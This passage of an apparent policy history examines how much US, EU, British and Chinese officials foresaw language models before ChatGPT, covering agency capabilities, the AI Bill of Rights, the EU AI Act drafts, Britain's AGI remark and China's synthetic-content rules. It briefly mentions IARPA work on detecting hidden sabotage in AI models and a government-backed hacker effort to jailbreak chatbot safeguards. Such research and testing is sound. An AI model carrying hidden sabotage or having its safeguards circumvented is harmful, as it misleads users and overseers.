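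Microsoft's top-secret version of GPT-4 is better evidence that the agencies had no comparable model of their own. Adapting the commercial product took a year and a half, which would have been an odd use of time if the government already had something as good. A government model would presumably have run on a classified network from the start, and officials could have offered a version of it to the people waiting for Microsoft's. Sheetal Patel, a CIA assistant director, said in April 2024 that there was "a race to get generative AI onto intelligence data".

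The agencies' dependence on companies has grown. According to the officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer, by 2026 the agencies had too few of Nvidia's newest chips to run the latest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks, because they had not budgeted for suitable data centres in earlier years. The White House let the NSA keep using a model from Anthropic although the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain threat. An agency with its own frontier model would have had less need for that exception. Defense One (2026) reported that a national security directive in June 2026 ordered intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry, and that the government was seeking access to models before their release.

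Remarks by Gilbert Herrera, who became the NSA's head of research in 2021, are harder to reconcile with a secret lead. His directorate is the largest research organisation in American intelligence, and part of its job is to keep technology from surprising the agency. In May 2023 he told The Record (*The NSA's research chief on emerging tech*) that AI was developing "much faster than I ever expected" and that its progress in writing was "beyond belief". About a year later he described ChatGPT to MeriTalk as "a fundamental change in AI". If the NSA had built anything comparable, Herrera would very probably have known.

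The evidence makes it very unlikely that an American agency had a better general-purpose language model than GPT-4 in 2022. A secret copy of GPT-3 is possible, since it would have been cheap and easy to hide, but an agency would have learned little from it that OpenAI's paying customers couldn't. Specialised systems for translation or imagery almost certainly existed, and some may have been better than anything on the market, but agencies could not have predicted from them that a chatbot would soon pass law exams.

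### Research chiefs on being outspent

Several research chiefs have said that their budgets are small compared with those of AI companies. Rick Muller, a successor of Jason Matheny as director of IARPA, the agencies' research funder, said that private spending on AI research "dwarfs" what IARPA can do, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *IARPA Director*. IARPA therefore looks for questions that companies will not answer soon. Two of its programmes examine AI models that other people build. One tries to detect hidden sabotage, and the other, which McKinnon managed, studies the biases and weaknesses of language models. Herrera likewise told MeriTalk that large language models were expensive to make but cheap to use.

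The Pentagon's AI chief, Radha Plumb, said much the same about government as a whole, noting that federal investment "pales in comparison" to private capital (The Washington Times, 2024). All these remarks came after ChatGPT, when companies were spending far more than they had in 2020. GPT-3's final training run would have cost a few million dollars, so the agencies' restraint at that time probably reflected their priorities more than a lack of money. They had a great deal of material to translate and sort, but no obvious mission that required software to write essays.

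### *Global Trends 2040*

Even without a secret model, an agency could have made better forecasts than outsiders. The clearest public evidence comes from the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the agencies and has published a long-range report every four years since 1997. The council's *Global Trends 2040* appeared in spring 2021, within weeks of the National Security Commission on AI's final report and almost a year after GPT-3.

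The council expected AI to benefit "almost every aspect of life" by 2040, through better healthcare, safer transport, personalised education and improved software for everyday tasks. It thought AI would transform nearly all industries, creating some kinds of jobs and ending others, and that people would commonly work in teams with machines. It warned about fake videos, surveillance by authoritarian governments and AI in weapons. Much of this already looks sound, but most of it would also have been safe to predict if progress had been half as fast. The council gave no date earlier than 2040 and named no task that AI would learn to do.

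The section on AI does not mention language models. Secrecy can't explain the omission, since GPT-3 was public and the commission had discussed it at length. A chart of machine intelligence uses antilock brakes, spam filters, facial recognition and self-driving cars to show the progress of narrow AI. AGI appears further up, with the note "AGI emergence and capability are unclear". The note was more cautious than the commission's draft, which had said breakthroughs in general AI were decades away. That caution makes it look better in hindsight, but a policymaker in 2021 would have learned almost nothing from it.

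The council also emphasized data over computing power, unlike the people who would soon design the chip controls. Under the heading "Data Will Be King", it predicted that countries and companies already investing in data would have an advantage. It mentioned computing power only in passing, as one of three things that made AI possible. On this point the council was behind Ben Buchanan, who had argued the previous summer for emphasizing computing power over data.

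The National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* states that its goal is to help readers prepare for a range of futures, not to predict a specific one. The council chose AI as a topic after consulting technology leaders, and in the acknowledgements it thanks the RAND Corporation, the Brookings Institution and Oxford Economics, among others, for research. The public report was therefore partly a collection of outside opinion. The council also writes classified assessments, and one of them may have examined language models closely. If so, any influence it had is not visible in the plans of the agencies the council served, which were still calling themselves followers that summer.

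### A warning about China in 2017

The agencies had heard from at least one AI developer well before GPT-3. In 2026 the New Yorker reported that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Altman said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that when officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, notes that the agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

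The story relies on officials' memories of conversations from about nine years earlier, and an official who turned Altman away has a motive to remember having good reasons. China's national AI plan, published that July, may have made a secret project sound plausible, but a public plan to develop an industry is very different from a crash programme to build AGI.

If the account is accurate, intelligence officials heard three years before GPT-3 that someone running a serious laboratory thought AGI was worth billions of dollars. The company making the pitch wanted their money, and it also made a claim about China that they could check. Intelligence agencies are good at checking foreign claims, and they seem to have checked this one well. They were less equipped to judge the company's other claim, that a small laboratory could make extraordinary progress with enough computing power. Two years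 after the pitch, Microsoft invested $1 billion on that premise.

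## How officials in Washington reacted to ChatGPT

On 4 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a 73-page guide to protecting people from harmful uses of AI. Its five principles are that automated systems should be safe, not discriminate, respect privacy, come with notice and an explanation, and leave people a way to reach a human instead. According to Diamond, officials later called it a foundation for their approach to AI, although the office noted at the front that it is not binding and "does not constitute U.S. government policy". It is a good record of what the president's science advisers considered important about AI just before ChatGPT's release.

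### What the Blueprint covered

The main text and appendix do not mention language models. Most of the examples are software that sorts, scores or monitors people, such as a hospital program that predicted sepsis badly and a hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". One example is a text-analysis program that classed "I'm a Jew" as a negative statement and "I'm a Christian" as a positive one. Customer service chatbots appear as a success story because companies pass difficult questions to a person. For schools, the office listed algorithms that claim to detect cheating and plagiarism, but not software that could write essays, which became one of teachers' first worries about ChatGPT.

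The office had access to people who knew about language models. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-written a widely read critique of them in 2021, spoke at one of the six panels it co-hosted. It also met DeepMind, Google, Meta and Microsoft, though its list of meetings does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The office probably left language models out because it spent a year asking the public and experts about harm from automated systems, and in 2022 few people had lost a home or a job because of a language model. When Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) announced the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, they too gave early cancer detection and help for farmers, rather than language models, as examples of what AI could do.

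The Blueprint is too general to count as a forecast of chatbots. It covers any software that makes decisions about people or interacts with them in ways that could affect their rights, including systems that "may not yet exist". It also calls for testing before release and access for independent evaluators. All of this can apply to a chatbot, but also to almost any other software. In January 2023, Hine and Floridi (2023) observed that the Blueprint treats AI "as a system, not as a source of outputs". That approach suits a program that decides who gets a mortgage, but much of the risk from a chatbot depends on what it writes and what the user does with the text.

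Three days after the Blueprint, the Commerce Department issued the chip export controls, with limits that best fit the training of large AI models. Two groups of officials in the same administration were evidently focused on quite different kinds of AI.

### The first four months

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave an invited talk on the Blueprint at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that was under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next few months, the administration's main publications on AI came from work already in progress. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology released a framework for managing AI risks. Congress had ordered the framework, and the Blueprint had said to expect it that winter. Biden also signed an order telling agencies to root out bias in the AI they used, a subject the Blueprint had covered at length.

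By late March, officials had to answer questions about much larger risks. Elon Musk and many others had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the letter, she pointed to the Blueprint and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way, a phrase she used five times in the exchange published by Fox News. She referred follow-up questions to the National Security Council, which had not commented more than 24 hours later.

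Jean-Pierre's answer had a basis, since senior officials had begun meeting regularly about AI. But four months after ChatGPT's release, she had no new policy to announce, and the document she cited did not mention the technology that had prompted the question.

### The demonstrations to Biden

Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, showed Biden ChatGPT in the Oval Office. Steven Levy's 2024 interview with her, which Ben's Bites reproduced, dates the meeting to March 2023, while Diamond puts it in early April. The meeting took place after Biden gave Bruce Springsteen a medal on 21 March, so GPT-4 was already public.

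At the medal ceremony, Biden had joked about a lawsuit between Springsteen's home state, New Jersey, and his own, Delaware. His aides asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader, write a legal brief about it and turn it into a Springsteen song. They also had an image generator draw his dog behind the Oval Office desk. Biden said he couldn't believe it could do that. According to the TIME article *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), he immediately asked how people would use the technology and what other countries were doing. Prabhakar told Levy that Biden already knew about AI, and that the main change in that period was "his sense of urgency".

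Biden's aides had chosen a subject to amuse him, and his reaction reveals little about what his specialists knew. The timing of the demonstration is more informative. Prabhakar said it gave Biden "direct experience" of the technology, which suggests that he had not used it before. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had already reached 100 million monthly users in January. Presidents seldom try new software themselves, but if Biden's staff had expected this advance to matter so much, they would have had good reason to show it to him sooner.

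Levy also writes that Prabhakar had been "methodically educating top officials" about AI before the demonstration. This is a sign of only limited preparation, because she took the job in October 2022 and could have done at most two months of that teaching before ChatGPT's release.

Biden's public language about AI changed quickly. On 4 April he told his science council that whether AI was dangerous "remains to be seen", according to Fortune's *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address* (2023). In June he told reporters that he doubted any technology in human history had brought such potential for fundamental change, and twice called it "staggering".

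### From the spring meetings to the executive order

By spring 2023, senior officials were meeting two or three times a week to work on AI policy, Diamond reported. AI also became a regular topic at the Saturday strategy sessions of Biden's closest advisers. An unnamed member of the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, described a "wake-up call" inside the government and said they would have given very different answers six months earlier. Other people who had advised the White House told Diamond they had worried that it was not paying enough attention to AI. These advisers had seen the administration before and after ChatGPT and agreed that its attention to AI had increased, though advisers often think their own subject deserves more attention.

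The faster pace also had causes other than ChatGPT. Jeff Zients, who had experience in the technology sector, became White House chief of staff in February, and one senior official called him an "accelerator" of the AI work. Officials also wanted to avoid repeating Washington's failure to regulate social media early.

That spring, officials were compiling an inventory of existing regulations that could apply to AI, to find out where they needed new ones. This is better evidence that they were unprepared than anyone's recollection of the mood. They could have compiled the inventory in 2021 or 2022 without any secret information, and it would have been an obvious place to start if the White House had expected language models to need rules within a year or two.

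Officials also had little practice at testing the models. At a festival in Texas in March, they became interested in a workshop where community college students tried to break an AI model. O'Brien (2023) reports in *White House is working with hackers to ‘jailbreak’ ChatGPT’s safeguards* that their interest led to a plan for thousands of hackers to test models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others that summer, following the Blueprint's guidelines. The idea came from outside the government. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said such outside testing "hasn't really been done before."

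In May 2023, Vice President Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, and Biden briefly joined them. In July, leading companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. On 30 October, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, Biden signed a 20,000-word executive order on AI. The order required developers to report new high-end language models to the Commerce Department, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rise of the chatbot* (2023).

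The reporting requirement applied to models trained on more than 10^26 operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, so officials were writing a rule for models larger than any then known. But informed outsiders already widely expected larger models.

Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint, later recalled that the administration was under pressure after ChatGPT and moved fast. In *Biden's legacy on AI policy*, she told Shivaram that one of the administration's legacies was showing that government "can move much more quickly" than people expect. Nelson left the White House in February 2023, so she saw only the first weeks of the response from inside. Her account is consistent with both surprise and preparation, because the pressure came from outside and some of the principles officials used were already written.

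The Blueprint came out before ChatGPT, but the Washington Examiner's review of the year dated it to early 2023, which made it look like a response to ChatGPT. Critics who remember events in that order will underestimate how much officials had done beforehand.

### The Pentagon and DARPA

In May 2023 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a defence technology conference that he was "scared to death" of how people might use ChatGPT. He worried that its fluent, confident answers would persuade people even when they were wrong, making it an ideal tool for disinformation. The remark by Martell, a machine-learning specialist, expressed more alarm about how people would use the technology than astonishment that it existed.

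In August 2023, more than eight months after ChatGPT's release, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study where the armed forces could use generative AI safely. Individual offices had probably begun experimenting earlier. The same month DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to provide their technology to competitors.

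DARPA had been funding research on detecting falsified text, images and video for several years, so its specialists had expected convincing machine-made media to become a problem. But for its new contest, the agency turned to companies for the leading models, as the intelligence agencies were doing.

### Who had seen what

The reference page *GPT-4* quotes OpenAI's statement that it spent eight months on safety work before the launch, so the company had GPT-4 by August 2022. OpenAI let a limited number of outside experts test it under confidentiality agreements. It also showed the model to Bill Gates, who later wrote that in September 2022 he watched it correctly answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from an advanced school biology exam.

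Members of Congress were the first officials publicly known to have had a preview of GPT-4. The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023) reports that Altman previewed the model at an off-the-record breakfast in January 2023, two months before its release. The article does not make clear whether he demonstrated it or only described it.

| Date | Who | What they saw |
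|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Some lawmakers | DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator |
| By May 2021 | Ben Buchanan and other Georgetown researchers | GPT-3, which they tested as a writer of disinformation |
| August 2022 | OpenAI staff | GPT-4 |
| September 2022 | Bill Gates | A demonstration of GPT-4 |
| 30 November 2022 | The public | ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | Members of Congress | A preview of GPT-4 |
| 14 March 2023 | The public | GPT-4 |
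| Late March or early April 2023 | President Biden | ChatGPT and an image generator |
| Mid-May 2023 | 60 House members | ChatGPT |

The table lists no White House official with early access to GPT-4 because the published accounts of this period do not identify one. Gates saw the model before any official identified in those accounts. An official may still have had access, since the January breakfast was off the record and OpenAI's testers had to keep quiet. Officials may also have heard something from Microsoft or from the laboratory staff who visited Jake Sullivan.

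Buchanan's study is the best evidence that a White House specialist understood language models well before ChatGPT. In it, he and his colleagues examined the same kind of misuse that worried Martell two years later. OpenAI cited the study in its report on GPT-4. A university think tank had published it, so outsiders could read the same findings.

In 2022 Kevin McCarthy, then the House Republican leader, took some members of Congress to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a crash course on AI, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (Goba, 2023). Most of their colleagues had not had such lessons, and in April 2023 House leaders held a briefing for all members that some described as "AI 101". At a dinner the following month, when ChatGPT had been public for nearly six months, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had it write a bill naming a post office after one of the hosts,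 which drew chuckles and raised eyebrows.

Altman defended public release as a way to give institutions time to adjust. In Senate testimony that May, which The Spokesman-Review covered, he argued that releasing "relatively weak" and "deeply imperfect" systems helps society discover their risks. On this view, officials would learn from the released product along with everyone else. Altman's briefings gave some officials a little extra warning but also served his company's interest in shaping the rules.

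### Capability, adoption and political demand

Officials may have been surprised by what ChatGPT could do, by how many people used it, or by how urgently voters and politicians then demanded action. Each kind of surprise has different implications for whether the government had foreseen the technology.

ChatGPT's capability seems to have surprised Biden and many members of Congress. Gilbert Herrera, a senior technical official at the NSA, said it surprised him too. The evidence suggests that AI policy specialists in the White House were not surprised. Buchanan had tested GPT-3, and a specialist who had followed the models OpenAI was already selling had little reason to find ChatGPT astonishing.

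The speed of ChatGPT's adoption surprised almost everyone. Fortune (2023) noted in March that people had known for at least a year that GPT-4 was coming, whereas ChatGPT had gone viral unexpectedly. OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a "research preview", and its own staff later said that the response surprised them. Officials who failed to predict the number of users therefore did no worse than the company itself. The sharp change in AI researchers' forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys suggests that many of them had underestimated the technology as well as the public's response to it.

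Political demand explains most of the change inside the White House. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, told Diamond that Congress and the White House "went into high gear" after ChatGPT spread concern about AI to the public. Officials could have done this without changing their beliefs about AI. Even an adviser who had expected rapid progress since 2020 would have worked faster once the chief of staff wanted weekly meetings. The new urgency is therefore only weak evidence that individual specialists had failed to anticipate the advances.

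Washington's reaction is stronger evidence about the people who set priorities. Before November 2022, they could have ordered the inventory of regulations, arranged tests of language models or shown the president the technology, with little effort and without revealing any secret. If they expected language models to become a major public issue soon, they made surprisingly few visible preparations outside the chip controls.

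## What European, British and Chinese policy showed before ChatGPT

In the two years before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the European Union was amending a draft AI law, Britain had a ten-year AI strategy, and China was finishing rules on machine-made content. Officials in all three places had published something about general-purpose AI, AGI or computer-written text before the release. They also published texts afterwards, so we can compare the two sets and see what they changed because of ChatGPT.

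### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use the developer specifies. Developers of software that screens job applicants or marks exams would face strict requirements, because the Commission considered those purposes high-risk. Chatbot developers would mostly just have to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine.

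Language models fit badly into this scheme. The same model can write a poem or rank job applicants, so its developer can truthfully say the model has no particular purpose. If a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on the model, the firm becomes responsible for a system whose training data it has never seen.

Member governments noticed the problem early. They amend EU laws through the Council of the EU, whose chair passes to a different country every six months. Slovenia held the chair in late 2021. After 18 governments sent written comments, it prepared a first partial revision for a meeting on 30 November, exactly a year before ChatGPT's release. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) shows that Slovenia added an article on general-purpose AI, whose examples included question answering, translation, and audio and video generation. The article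 would have left such systems out of the law unless someone used them in a high-risk application. The issue does not seem to have been a priority, since the Council's progress report that month described an exemption for national security as the main change to the law's scope.

France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed the policy. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the French draft of 13 May deleted Slovenia's article and gave some duties to developers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes, including a duty to cooperate with companies building on their systems. The Czech Republic, which chaired the Council from July, kept general-purpose AI in the law but left the European Commission to work out the detailed obligations later.

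| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft | Exempt unless used in a high-risk application |
| May 2022 | French draft | Some duties if high-risk uses are possible |
| July to December 2022 | Czech drafts and Council position | Duties apply, with details to follow |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for developers of "foundation models" |

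Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* notes that the position's arrangement for general-purpose AI was already in earlier Czech drafts. The Council's work on the subject was therefore not a response to ChatGPT.

Before ChatGPT's release, the Council had written rules for general-purpose systems, meaning finished products. It had not written separate rules for the underlying model, which one company may supply to thousands of products. The Diplomat's *China Is Blazing a Trail in Regulating Generative AI* (2023) is therefore partly right that ChatGPT caught the AI Act's drafters off guard, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* is partly right to date the law's section on AI models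 to the period after ChatGPT.

The European Parliament added such rules in June 2023. It used the term "foundation model", which Stanford researchers had introduced in August 2021, and asked developers to reduce foreseeable risks and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The late addition left an inconsistency in the final law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the definition of a "serious incident" refers only to AI systems, although the section on models also uses it.

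The Council's reasons for acting are better evidence of what it anticipated than the dates on which it acted. In the French draft, the Council of the EU (2022) justified the new duties by the "peculiar nature" of general-purpose systems and the need to share responsibilities fairly along the chain of suppliers. It gave much the same reason in a note the following year. This reasoning concerns who should bear the cost of complying with the law, and it would have been just as valid if language models had stopped improving in 2021. The drafters understood that one system could have many uses, but they did not predict what such a system would soon be able to do.

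The French and Czech drafts also lacked any measure of a model's power, such as training compute, to decide which developers had duties. The final EU law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, about half the estimate for GPT-4. Officials could have proposed such a threshold in 2022, since the scaling laws were already public.

### Britain's sentence about AGI

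The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (September 2021) was more direct about powerful AI. It said the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, where "non-aligned" means pursuing goals that people do not share. Six months earlier, by contrast, the US National Security Commission on AI had discussed general AI mainly as a research goal.

Britain's National AI Strategy gave no date for AGI. It noted that AI research had gone through repeated cycles of hype since the 1950s, with the promised results always "about 20 years away". It took the "firm stance" that the government should watch the technology closely and take the possibility of AGI seriously, while giving priority to systems that already existed. It also predicted that AI would disrupt society long before any system "wakes up". That prediction has held up better than the American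 commission's "decades away", though mostly because it is harder to prove wrong.

Nothing in the passage suggests secret knowledge. Its linked sources are a 2016 *MIT Technology Review* article about the existential risk of AI and a public web page by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Elsewhere the authors called computing power a "dominant trend" in the past decade's AI breakthroughs and linked to an OpenAI blog post. An informed outsider would have known all of this.

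The money went to other things. The strategy includes a list of the main items in the £2.3 billion that the government had invested in AI since 2014:

- £372 million for British AI companies, through a state-owned bank
- £250 million for AI in the health service
- £250 million for connected and self-driving vehicles
- £172 million for a computing centre
- up to £100 million for 1,000 new doctoral students
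- over £46 million for research fellowships

None of these items is for the risk from AGI, and the section on that risk has no budget. According to that section, the national research programme's work on AI theory would "support safety", so a little money may have reached work on the risk indirectly.

Most of the promised actions were meant to gather information. Within six months, the government would set up "horizon scanning" to become more aware of AI safety. Over a year or more, officials would work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks. The Office for AI, a small policy team, would coordinate assessments of long-term risk, which would include "evaluating technical expertise in government". Officials presumably did not yet know how much expertise they had. A government that expected very capable models within two years would have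 needed to begin hiring people who could test them.

In April 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Britain announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, which later became the body that tests unreleased models. That sum was about 4 percent of what the government reported investing in AI over the seven years to 2021. The government's AI strategy had promised a White Paper on regulating AI by early 2022, but the government published it in March 2023. AI may not have been the reason for the delay, because Britain had three prime ministers in 2022.

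The government also changed how it thought about risk. The 2021 paper covered current problems, such as deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people), and the distant prospect of AGI, but said much less about the models that might come in between. In a later paper with five scenarios for 2030, the UK government argued that frontier models could be disruptive or dangerous "without being an AGI". It now judged a model by its abilities and uses rather than by whether it matched people at every task. The GPT-3 and Codex papers already provided enough evidence to make that argument in 2021.

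The sentence about AGI therefore shows that somebody in the British government took an unfashionable idea seriously and got it into an official document. It had a date, but it contained no forecast that could be proved wrong and no funding commitment.

### Wu Dao 2.0

China is the most interesting of the three cases because a government-backed institute there built a very large model. On 1 June 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence unveiled Wu Dao 2.0, which could produce images, and text in Chinese and English. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times presented it as a sign of the country's ambition to lead the world in AI (*Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model*, 2021).

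The number of parameters makes Wu Dao 2.0 look more advanced than it was. GPT-3 uses every parameter to process each piece of text. Wu Dao 2.0 consists partly of many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them, so training it took far less compute than its total size suggests. Google had used the same method for Switch Transformer, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model whose size record Wu Dao 2.0 broke. A model's loss also depends on compute and data, so nobody could conclude from the announcement that Wu Dao 2.0 was better than GPT-3.

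The announcement does show that people close to the Chinese state were betting on large models 18 months before ChatGPT. The lead researcher, Tang Jie of Tsinghua University, said the model was meant to help machines think like humans and go "beyond the Turing test", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Wu Dao 2.0*. *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021) reported that senior members of the academy believed they were in a race. But they entered it after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, so they were responding to a public result.

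The search for a secret government model in the United States found none, and the nearest Chinese equivalent was public. Its makers wanted it widely known and announced it at a public forum, so any foreign analyst could read about it the same week.

It is less clear how far the academy's expectations spread through the government. China's internet regulator and its science ministry are separate organisations, and officials can fund an institute without sharing its researchers' views. The regulator's own documents are better evidence of what its officials expected.

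### China's rules on synthetic content

In November 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, completed rules on "deep synthesis", its term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Officials adopted the *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) on 3 November. The rules are dated 25 November, five days before ChatGPT's release, and took effect on 10 January 2023.

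The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) clearly apply to chatbots. AGORA's translation lists "question-and-answer dialogues" among the technologies covered. Companies offering "smart dialogue" or "smart writing" that imitates a person must label the text if it could mislead the public. They must also check users' identities, review what users type and what the software produces, and keep records.

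Chinese officials had put chatbots into a draft of the regulation ten months before ChatGPT. The regulator published the draft for comment in January 2022, and Creemers (2022), who translated it as *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, gives almost the same words about dialogues and smart writing as the final version. Those words were therefore not a last-minute addition, although the regulator did not post the final version online until 11 December, when ChatGPT was already famous. *ChatGPT and Text Fakes*, by the law firm Cravath, calls the final version the first national AI regulation to deal explicitly with generated text.

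The inclusion of text in the rules shows less foresight than it seems to. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank that interviewed some of the regulator's advisers, traces the rules to worries about deepfakes. In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese app store within days and caused a public outcry. The regulator issued a first, rather crude rule that November. In December 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for proper regulation of deepfakes.

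The broader term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent, the company that owns WeChat. Tencent had plans for AI-generated media and feared that strict rules on deepfakes would hold back the whole industry. In May 2020 its research institute published a report that proposed the term as a more neutral name and described many useful applications. The regulator adopted the name and a similarly broad definition, which included generated text. It may have been planning broad rules anyway, but if Tencent's report was the cause, chatbots came under regulation partly because a company had lobbied for gentler treatment of deepfakes.

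Officials soon decided that the rules were inadequate. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) explains that labels make sense for a fake video but work less well for text from a language model, which people can use for almost anything. The rules also covered only services provided over the internet, so they left out software that runs offline. Regulators and their advisers began work on a second regulation, and on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT's release, they published a draft covering nearly the same technologies. The 2022 rules stayed in force, and the draft required companies to keep following them when labelling generated content. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

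| Subject | Rules of November 2022 | Draft of April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Content named | Text, images, sound, video, virtual scenes | Text, images, sound, video, code |
| Training data | Keep it secure and protect personal information | Also ensure that it is accurate, objective and diverse |
| Truth of the output | No fake news | All output must be "true and accurate" |
| Check before release | Security assessment for services that could sway public opinion | Security assessment submitted to the regulator for any public service |
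| Unacceptable output | Deal with it and report it | Also retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat |

In 2022 the regulator was concerned with people who used software to deceive others. By April 2023 it was also concerned with models that state falsehoods without anyone intending it, and with what models absorb from their training data. It had missed both problems in 2022, though they were well documented in research on GPT-3. The new requirements were unrealistic, since no developer knew how to guarantee that a language model's output would be true, and the regulator relaxed them considerably in the final version that July. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that the 2022 rules "did not anticipate the power or popularity" of the new models.

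### How surprised was Beijing?

The clearest reports of surprise in China are about companies. Fortune (2023) wrote that ChatGPT's success appeared to have surprised the country's technology giants, which were rushing to catch up. Officials were more guarded. At a science ministry briefing on 24 February 2023, the minister, Wang Zhigang, said that the government should not restrict the technology too much (Taipei Times, 2023).

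Nine days later, Wang said that China had done a lot of planning and research on chatbots but might still have much to do to match OpenAI. He compared it to football, in which everyone dribbles and shoots but "it is not easy to be as good as Messi", according to Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023). Wang was admitting that China was behind, not that he had failed to see the technology coming. As a minister responsible for science, he also had an obvious reason to mention the planning. Still, his comparison would have been odd if the government had believed that Wu Dao 2.0 put China ahead.

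The regulator drafted a second regulation only three months after the first took effect, which is stronger evidence of surprise than anything officials said. It would have needed the second less if it had written the first for models as capable and popular as ChatGPT. But Chinese regulators often add to their technology rules this way, so the regulator may have been less surprised than the speed suggests.

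### Public sources and existing machinery

China nevertheless had the most useful preparation of the three. In 2021 its regulator created a registry in which companies must describe their algorithms, because of worries about news apps that choose what people read. When chatbots arrived, the regulator required their developers to register too, and began withholding approval until it was satisfied that a model was safe. The registry gave officials a way to control language models, although they hadn't designed it for that. They may not have understood the technology well. The Carnegie Endowment cites a Wall Street Journal report that company representatives had to use metaphors to explain algorithms to them.

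Institutions probably explain the speed of each response better than foresight does. The Chinese regulator could draft binding rules in four months because it already had the authority to issue them. Britain could commit £100 million in five months because ministers control spending. The EU had been discussing general-purpose AI for a year when ChatGPT appeared. Apart from China's clauses on text, neither China nor Britain had been publicly discussing rules for it that long. Yet the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, because the Parliament and 27 governments had to agree on them first.

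As far as is known, all three governments drew their ideas from open sources. European officials worked from one another's written comments, the British authors linked to a magazine article, and Chinese regulators borrowed from a company report and sometimes consulted more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation. British and Chinese intelligence agencies may have written fuller, secret assessments of language models. If so, any warnings in them did not lead Britain to budget for the risk it had named, and the Chinese regulator still had to draft more rules within months.

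## What White House advisers later said they had known

Between December 2024 and August 2025, five people who had worked on AI in the Biden or Trump White House spoke publicly about how close AGI was, or about how much they could learn about the AI companies from inside government. Officials in Europe, Britain and China have said little about what they privately expected of AI.

| Date | Speaker and post | Likely access | Statement |
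|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser for AI | Classified material and company briefings | General-purpose AI matters greatly for national security; no date for AGI |
| March 2025 | Buchanan, two months after leaving | The same, up to January | AGI-like systems probably within a few years |
| August 2025 | Jake Sullivan, national security adviser 2021–2025 | The widest of the five, up to January | AGI soon is a "distinct possibility", not a certainty |
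| Summer 2025 | Dean Ball, White House science office, four months in 2025 | Company meetings and some non-public analysis | Knew little more about the laboratories than a well-connected podcaster |
| 9 August 2025 | David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto | Company leaders, probably classified material | "Doomer narratives were wrong" |
| August 2025 | Sriram Krishnan, Trump's senior policy adviser on AI | Probably similar to Sacks's | Imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" |

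The column on access is partly guesswork from each person's job, since none of them has published a list of the briefings they received.

### Buchanan in and out of office

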